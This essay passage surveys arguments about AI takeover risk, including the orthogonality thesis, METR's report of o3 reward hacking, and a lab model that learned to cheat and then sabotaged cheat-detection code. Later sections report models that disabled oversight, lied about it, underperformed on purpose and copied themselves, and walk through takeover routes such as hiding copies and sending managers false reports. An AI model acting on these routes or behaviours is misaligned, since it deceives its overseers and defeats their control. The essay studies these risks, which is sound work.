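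Another commenter objected that an AI must care about many things to work at all, including having accurate beliefs and making plans that people won't detect, and asked why it should be harder to make it care about what humans mean. The best answer is that accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so a developer who rewards success of any kind will tend to get them. Doing what humans mean is useful for far fewer goals. A selfish AI could do it for a long time while humans can reward or punish it, but might stop once it no longer needs them.

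Russell compares the danger to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build an optimizing machine, give it an objective and set it going. He proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it learn this from them. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so is evidence that it has made a mistake. It would respond to protests much as Loosemore expected, but only because people had designed it to.

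In his letter, Pinker accuses Russell of a "two-step" in which Russell imagines an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards, then announces that we must have safeguards. Pinker thinks engineers would add them anyway. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that a machine without safeguards would be too stupid to be dangerous.

Bensinger's distinction answers that argument. The paperclip maximizer doesn't have to misunderstand anyone, and Loosemore's contradiction doesn't arise if the machine doubts its facts but not its goal of making paperclips. Mitchell can still object that an intelligence which understands us perfectly but shares none of our values may be impossible to build, even though it is easy to describe. Con artists are evidence against the strongest form of her view, since they understand what a widow wants to do with her savings and take them anyway,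 but they are still people and have most of ordinary human psychology.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a more formal objection. They reduced the standard argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

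The argument concludes from two premises that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about *general intelligence*, like ours but greater. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone has supplied. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway is invalid even if its premises are true. For example, feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark.

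Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means instrumental intelligence, they couldn't see how the AI becomes dangerous. The program AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go but, like a chess engine, takes nothing beyond the board into account. To become a threat, it would have to notice that it needs electricity, or that it could bribe its opponent. They compare this difference to the one between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

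But if the AI can think as broadly as a general, they see no reason for its thinking to stop there. They imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that can realize it won't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. People can question their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing. If general intelligence includes this ability, the claim that it can be combined with any goal needs a new defence.

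Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that AlphaGo+++ can think all of these thoughts but may still reject some of them. Intelligence helps a being avoid false conclusions as well as reach true ones, so a more intelligent being is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the AI values only victories at Go, and "important" means important to the AI, then the thought that something is more important than winning is false, and the AI rejects it for that reason.

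He also explained why an AI that questioned its goal would usually keep it. A paperclip maximizer that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Switching would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer agrees and rewrites its goal because this leads to the most paperclips. It has reflected on its goal and revised it without any moral insight.

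The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of the dispute. He thinks his opponents could still be right if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but doesn't rule it out.

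Even a perfectly moral AI might not keep humans safe. If the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, such an AI might replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström answers the charge of invalidity by defining intelligence in both premises as the ability to achieve goals in the real world, including by thinking about ethics wherever that is useful. The second premise then makes a stronger claim, but not an obviously false one. However, he doesn't show that real AIs will have a single clear goal by which they judge every proposal to change it. He doubts that people have one, and he suspects that we change our aims so readily because we are confused about what they are.

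An AI that learned from human writing might be confused in the same way. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that reflection could lead AIs towards a limited number of stable goals. If so, safety would depend on starting an AI close enough to a good goal.

Müller and Cannon object to one argument that superintelligence could end humanity, but they don't conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause "significant damage", perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

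### Models that know better

Before language models, no AI understood instructions well enough for anyone to test whether it would understand them and still act against them. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the latest ones were *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software worked out the correct answer first so it could check the program's output. o3's program searched the scoring software for that answer and returned it instead of calculating anything. It also disabled a function the software needed to time the program properly.

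METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a broader set. o3 could see the scoring code in the first set, which may partly explain the difference. METR asked o3 ten times whether this conduct matched what the user wanted, and it said no each time. On one task, it still cheated in most attempts after METR told it to use the intended method.

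The way developers train such models explains this better than misunderstanding does. They give the model many programming problems and run automatic tests on its solutions. When a solution passes, they adjust the model to make similar behaviour more likely. A solution that fools the tests earns the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training can strengthen both kinds of behaviour. The model may also get better at understanding what users want, but fooling the tests still earns the reward.

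The ten answers show that o3 could recognize cheating when asked about it, but they don't show that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked. Its tasks also encouraged it to get a high score. Understanding what people want without doing it is only one part of the paperclip story. The maximizer also pursues paperclips across the world and protects that goal from interference, and o3 showed no sign of wanting high scores in that way.

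Anthropic reported a more worrying result in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming exercises where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the job 12% of the time. The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. It cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour went away.

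This gives Mitchell some support, because the model's habits were connected, and what it learned from cheating depended on whether cheating meant disobeying someone. But the connection spread bad behaviour, and that kind of connection would not make an intelligent machine safe. Loosemore's hope has less support, because these models are sensitive to context and can explain what their users intended, yet they haven't redesigned themselves to act on those intentions.

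Language models also weaken part of Bensinger's argument. He assumed that programmers would have to write down an AI's goals before it could understand them. Developers now train a model on text first, so it already has a good idea of what "honest" or "helpful" means when they start to shape its behaviour. They can then describe what they want in ordinary English. But they still have to make the model act on that description, and o3 shows that training can teach a model to do something else.

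### Whether a system that misreads orders would get power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a practical version of the stupidity objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that a system would have to prove itself on small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A machine that took orders so literally would never be given control of a power station.

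This argument is about people and doesn't depend on what intelligence is, so Bensinger's distinction doesn't affect it. History offers some support for it. Pinker points out in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, largely because engineers and governments learned from accidents.

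Early testing works well when a fault shows up often, does limited damage at first, and is easy to recognize. A delivery robot's habit of driving through red lights is one such fault. The robot's owners also have a strong reason to fix it, since they would have to pay for the crashes. A restaurant that used the *Get Smart* robot would likewise notice its faults and remove it within a week.

Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose a system seriously misreads one order in 10,000, and its makers test it on 1,000 typical orders. They have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing no serious error. If customers then give it a million orders a day, it will misread about 100 of them daily. The makers will soon find out and can correct the errors if they are small, but people can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still change the machine.

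People may also know about a fault and use the system anyway. OpenAI had already released o3 to the public when METR described its cheating, and the model stayed on sale because it was useful. That was sensible for a model that mostly wrote text and code under human supervision. But it means that employers weigh a system's disregard for their wishes against its benefits, as they do with talented but unreliable employees. They may give the system more responsibility while its faults remain.

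In their conversation, Walker challenged Pinker's argument that people clever enough to build a superintelligence wouldn't be foolish enough to release an unsafe one. Walker said we should worry about the most careless developer rather than the typical one, especially if developers who skimp on safety build it first. Pinker replied that building an advanced system takes a large network of people, which subjects it to the ordinary constraints on companies and institutions. He was less sure about people who deliberately misuse AI, and said we don't know whether the defenders will outsmart them. His point about needing a large network is convincing for a teenager working alone, but less so for a large company in a race, which has plenty of staff and a strong reason to hurry.

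Testing is least useful against an AI that understands its orders but has a different aim, because it can pass every test of comprehension. If it also behaves well only because people can reward and correct it, its good conduct in small jobs is little evidence of what it would do with more power. A commenter on Bensinger's essay described a reward button that people press whenever an AI acts morally. While the AI is weak, it can get the button pressed only by behaving well, and its makers will conclude that they have taught it morality. Once it is strong enough to take control of the button, it no longer needs to please them.

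## What abilities a takeover would require

An AI whose goals conflict with ours would still need certain abilities to take control. Several writers have listed these abilities, but their lists only partly overlap because the writers had different disasters in mind.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers". A system has one if it greatly excels at the kind of task it covers. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power today, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model represents fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people.

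Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that bear on loss of control, and note that experts don't agree on what combination or level would be enough. The last list concerns extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes his team's 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

| List | Disaster | What the AI would need | Level of skill |
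|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI takes over the world | Improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity | Far above human in at least one |
| Carlsmith | People permanently lose power | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Above the best humans at some tasks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nobody can regain control | Acting as an agent, deception, inferring what people think, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, copying and adapting itself | None specified |
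| RAND, in Scientific American | Everyone dies | The goal of extinction, control of key physical systems, persuading people to help while hiding its actions, carrying on without people | None specified |

### What has to be superhuman

Only Bostrom and Carlsmith explicitly require superhuman skill. People already do everything on Bostrom's list, including improving AI, but he requires an AI to do these things better than people can. Carlsmith requires superhuman performance at some tasks, but only ordinary human planning and strategic awareness.

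Most adults have nearly all the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list. They can lie, guess what a colleague is thinking and notice when they are being tested. They can't copy themselves, but software is easy to copy. The hard part for an AI is finding a computer to run the copy on and keeping it running when people try to stop it.

RAND lists different requirements. The AI would need a goal, which takes no skill to have, and control of a physical system, which a government could simply hand over. To keep running without people, it would also need a whole industrial economy, which intelligence alone can't provide.

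Bengio and colleagues distinguish what an AI can reach from its abilities. They consider how critical the systems around it are, what access it has to the world, and what it is permitted to do. People normally decide all of this when they install the AI. Hacking matters because it can give an AI access that nobody granted.

### Killing everyone and taking control

Vermeer's team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to cause human extinction and examined whether it could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

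They concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. They thought engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Survivors would also isolate themselves, so the AI would have to hunt them down. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, although much stronger greenhouse gases might not. Vermeer thinks each of these plans would be immensely difficult, and that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail.

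The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else. The Observatory also objected that RAND's researchers gave no reason why a superintelligence would stick to three methods that they could think of.

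One reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked about extinction. That's fair, but a takeover is the more relevant disaster here, and it would need far fewer deaths. However, the Rotterdam example leaves out that the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country that could plainly bomb other cities. An AI would need a comparable force, or at least have to convince people that it had one.

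### The case that intelligence is overrated

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that intellectuals imagine AI takeovers because they overrate intellect. In the usual story, a machine with no body bribes, blackmails and persuades people into doing its work. Elkus compares this to Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone, relying on spies and officials who told him what he wanted to hear. Although he already ruled a great power, he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight.

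The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word *friction* for the trouble that arises when equipment breaks, reports turn out to be false, and other people don't do as they should. Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans encounter friction. Real people are good at frustrating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Elkus also points out that American health authorities, with all their experts and computers, couldn't get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he thinks a takeover would be harder.

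A takeover wouldn't necessarily require everyone's cooperation. Health officials needed hundreds of millions of people to change their habits, whereas a plotter can choose a few hundred who are greedy or easily fooled. But each additional accomplice makes the secret harder to keep. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Friction is therefore a serious problem for a secret plot, but less of a problem for an AI that openly does useful work while people give it more responsibility. Elkus says his objections don't decisively refute the takeover stories.

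Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a more general reason to doubt that a clever machine would be powerful. She argues that most human power comes from sharing and accumulating discoveries, although people often attribute our dominance over other animals to our intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more without being more intelligent, because he has inherited the work of everyone who lived between them.

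If Grace is right, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person wouldn't quickly invent better weapons than a whole society has. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with help from the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI that worked for people would mostly sell its labour, and its owners would keep the money. Grace also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

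One objection is that all humans have similar brains, so comparing people might not show the effects of a much bigger difference. Grace answers that human abilities vary widely. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be from 400 to 2,800. But most Mensa members aren't trying to take over anything, and their combined brainpower is a small part of society's. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She doubts that AI systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann could take over the world, but thinks those as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. An AI might also have better access than Bob to our inheritance, since it can read far more of what people have written and may be better at coordinating with other AIs.

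In a 2023 essay for *Noema* magazine, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than plants. This is a good reason not to infer disaster from superior intelligence, but it offers little reassurance because it also means that something can destroy us without being intelligent.

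In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but modern knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. In that sense, we are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can stop an AI's growing capability from turning into power, for example by limiting what it may do without approval.

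They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, an AI could hardly become superhuman at social manipulation, and its advantage in strategy would be smaller. But their prediction doesn't rule out Bostrom's other superpowers, since an AI only as persuasive as a good salesman might still be far better than anyone else at hacking.

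### What nobody can predict

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has written about the limits of prediction, argues that physics sets a ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent a machine is. His example is pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of

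5¹² ≈ 244 million.

If a player's measurement of the ball is off by the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, the error grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is the width of a bumper. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the player's prediction by only about four bounces.

Systems that magnify small errors like this are called *chaotic*. Weather is one example, and forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that individual neurons and small networks of them can also behave chaotically. Nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think it probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a particular person precisely for long.

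They don't claim that intelligence is useless against chaos. A machine may be able to predict the average behaviour of a chaotic system even if it can't predict any single outcome. A casino, for example, can't tell where the roulette ball will land but knows roughly how much the gamblers will lose each night.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also apply to humans, who live in the same chaotic world and still build cities and win wars. To show that an AI couldn't outdo us, someone would have to show that we have already found nearly all the regularities there are. An AI could also change a chaotic system to make it predictable. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but fast enough vibration can hold it upright. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter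 argued that a good planner would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

The replies convincingly rebut the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible. Chaos is still a good objection to stories in which an AI foresees everyone's every move for years. A general doesn't need that kind of foresight, since he can keep troops in reserve and adjust the plan as news comes in. An AI that did the same would have to make some of its moves where people could see them and might respond.

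### Who keeps the machines running

An AI's physical dependence on people may limit it more than chaos does. Richards and colleagues point out that people supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. To do without us, an AI would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and the laying of internet cables. This would take a long time because robots are improving much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to try to preserve humanity until then, because it would need us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen.

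The defence writer Peter Singer made a similar point in *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), when a *Terminator* sequel came out. He argued that something like Skynet could take over only if robots could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help. The Global Hawk, an American spy drone, could take off, fly 3,000 miles, watch for a terrorist for a day and land at its base, all on its own, but people on the ground had to refuel and repair it.

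Singer set three other conditions. The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power, they would have to be more intelligent than people but lack good qualities such as empathy, and people would need to have no working fail-safes. If instrumental convergence is right, a survival instinct isn't necessary, since a machine could protect itself merely to finish its job. Singer also mentioned the usual counterargument, that a superintelligent machine would find a way around all these barriers. It could, for instance, blackmail people into doing what it couldn't do itself.

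An AI that needed people would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, yet kept them enslaved. We depend on plants for oxygen, yet we clear forests and grow crops in rows. AI's dependence on human workers is therefore strong evidence against sudden extinction but much weaker evidence against a takeover.

Engineers at power stations and chip factories could resist a takeover by refusing to work, and the AI would eventually stop running. They would have to know what was happening, trust one another and be prepared to live without the services the AI provided. Their position may also weaken as machines take over more physical work. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND warned that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But those robots would also wear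 out, and people or machines would have to make spare parts.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the checkpoints argument formally. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of its resources, automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. Each step is a chance to intervene, so people can prevent the disaster if they make the right decisions. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once made the last point by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

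Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. By definition, it would be much better than us at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and hack into military networks without anyone giving it access. Before anyone tried to switch it off, it could copy itself elsewhere or make itself so essential to the power grid and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

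They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, because people could decide not to build a superintelligence. But people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised AI developers, who still understand little of how their models work. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but no leading lab paused.

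Their criticism of the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The criticism is much weaker for an AI only somewhat better than people, which might fail at any checkpoint. Most of their examples are also ways to get money, information or access. An AI could use these to get people to work for it, but a hacked power station still needs someone to replace a burnt-out transformer.

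### Steps and routes

Many of these disagreements depend on how the requirements combine. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates of the risk.

Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded. The AI must complete all five, so we multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Each step will probably work, but the plan as a whole will probably fail.

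Now suppose there are three independent routes to a takeover, each with only a 20% chance of success. The AI fails only if all three routes fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.49.

Each route will probably fail, but the chance of a takeover is almost even.

Sceptics mostly assume that an AI would have to meet every one of several conditions to take over. Vermeer says that an AI that didn't meet all four of RAND's requirements would fail, Singer lists conditions that must all hold, and Richards and colleagues describe a long series of checkpoints. People who are more worried tend to think an AI could succeed in any of several ways. Bostrom thinks an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other superpowers that way. Swoboda and colleagues offer several ways around each checkpoint, and the Existential Risk Observatory complains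 that RAND considered only three methods.

Carlsmith, who is worried, split his argument into six stages and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier stages had happened. Their product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Both calculations can mislead. People often judge each step separately, without assuming that the AI has already completed the earlier ones. An AI that had fooled its makers, stolen money and hidden for a year would probably be good at the next step too. If completing the first of the five steps made the others almost certain, the total would be close to 80%. The routes may also share a weakness. If one monitoring system would catch the AI on all three routes or on none, having three routes is no better than having one, and the total falls to 20%.

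Most realistic plans have both steps and routes. Suppose all three routes require the AI to stay hidden for a year, which it has a 50% chance of doing, and each route has a 20% chance of working if it does. The chance that at least one route works is then about 0.5 × 0.49, or 24%. The RAND study similarly has three ways to kill people and four requirements that apply to each.

People trying to stop an AI that follows the five-step plan need to block only one of the five steps, but if it has three separate routes, they have to block all three. A sceptic can always divide a plan into more steps, and a pessimist can always think of another route, so these calculations are only as reliable as the evidence for each number.

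### Where current systems stand

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities on their list, mostly in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. An AI playing a game explained its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. Models could often tell when researchers were testing them, and in some experiments they scored worse on purpose after learning that a high score would restrict their use. AI-written content could be as persuasive as human writing.

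The models were worse at surviving on their own. In the Apollo Research experiment, one copied itself to another server after researchers explained how, but models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that no current system could combine all these abilities in the real world for long enough to escape control. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so the judgment about how long they could keep going is the most outdated part of the assessment.

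AI's hacking ability has improved especially fast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated attacks that require many steps, and reported a significant improvement over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The change raised the estimated yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

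Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the cyber capabilities of its model Mythos Preview, so researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). They treated finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it as separate skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing such programs, a large and real jump. The researchers couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws in practice. Organizations recorded many more flaws after Anthropic gave them the model, but they were also spending much more on looking.

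Security specialists disagree about how much this skill matters outside the laboratory. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes views ranging from the claim that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the claim that small, freely available models can do similar things with the right setup. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many in the industry found the alarm excessive. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct the models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

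The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were more worried. In June they warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities away from malicious users.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model that needs an expert to guide it is unlikely to take over the world by itself, but it can make that expert much more dangerous. Even if models soon need no guidance, they will have only some of what the lists require. They still couldn't meet RAND's last requirement, to keep running without people, because people build the chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts.

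## How AI no smarter than people could be dangerous

A machine that thinks no better than a skilled person could still do great harm if it had millions of copies, if it worked too fast for anyone to step in, or if people had already put it in charge of something important. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with "no superhuman smarts needed". He thinks the usual focus on superintelligence may lead people to overlook a fairly "dumb" AI that is skilled only in the few areas that matter, such as cyberwarfare or biological warfare. The skill such an AI would need depends partly on the defences it faces.

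### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, sets aside why AIs might attack us and asks whether they would win. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it does. Whoever trained it could therefore use the same hardware afterwards to run an enormous number of copies:

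copies × time = training compute ÷ compute per second for one copy

Using figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training an AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. The developer could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year, or 600 million for six months. By Karnofsky's comparison, 300 million is over 1,000 times the number of Google employees, and it is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

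Karnofsky chose these inputs to fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times what she expected anyone to have available that year. With her central figures for both, 10^29 ÷ 10^15 gives about 3 million copies for a year, still more than the number of people in the American armed forces. Karnofsky says that her central assumptions would favour his argument, because she thought training would probably need more than 10^30 operations. The AI would then arrive later, but its makers would have more hardware to run it on.

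Today's training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the largest one it knows of, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one large technology company. But training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest runs will reach 10^30 operations around 2030, six years before Karnofsky's date.

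The computing power needed to run each copy is the least certain number in this estimate. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) for each word or piece of a word it writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 pieces a second would therefore need 10^13 operations per second, and Grok 4's training compute could run 1.6 million copies instead of 160,000. In practice there would be fewer, because chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

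Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that the hardware OpenAI had for running models could do the work of tens of millions of people, though only in the few kinds of job that the models could handle. Their calculation is speculative, but it suggests that the number of AI workers may not be what limits AI. The estimate doesn't fully support Karnofsky's argument, which depends on workers who can do almost any remote job.

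A developer could also run fewer but faster copies, such as 30 million that each think ten times as fast as a person. Speed helps most with work done entirely inside a computer. A hundred million copies could search a hundred million pieces of software for flaws at once, but they couldn't make a cell age faster in an experiment.

### What copies would need

Running all these copies would be expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Rogue copies would have to earn or steal money on that scale, or hide among copies that customers were already paying for.

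Such AIs would also need chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's models had seized all the rest, they would have had only seven to ten times as much hardware as before. To grow further, they would have needed new chips from factories that people run.

Cost is a weaker barrier than hardware because it is falling quickly. Since 2023, the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, the annual cost of running a copy would fall from $130,000 to $10,000 after one year and to less than $800 after two.

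People could also switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well while their numbers grow, then set up what he calls a headquarters, where they can run safely. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might take over a company's data centre and send its managers false reports of useful work. He doesn't think keeping the number of AIs small would help much, because even one escaped AI could run many copies of itself with enough rented computing power.

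Copies of one model would share its weaknesses. If a question got one copy to reveal their plan, it would probably work on the others too, and defenders who captured a copy could try thousands of questions on it. Three hundred million people have also lived different lives, so some of them will notice what others miss. Identical copies might lack that advantage, though they might agree more easily.

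The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't show the AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky openly assumes they would, starting from the premise that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. In a footnote, he says the AIs could communicate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but he doesn't explain why they would want the same thing. When he considers the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check, he replies that what matters is the total number of AIs compared with the number of humans, but this is true only if the AIs take the same side.

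In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger think an escaped AI would have two kinds of enemy, humans and other AIs. Its owners would probably still have its code and could run a second copy to hunt the first. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build a general AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years. That is about one success a week, which might not give any AI long enough to get decisively ahead.

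Karnofsky makes a good case that AIs no smarter than people could defeat us if they all joined forces. But a real conspiracy would have to recruit copies that were busy with other people's work, under different owners, without any of them revealing the plot.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

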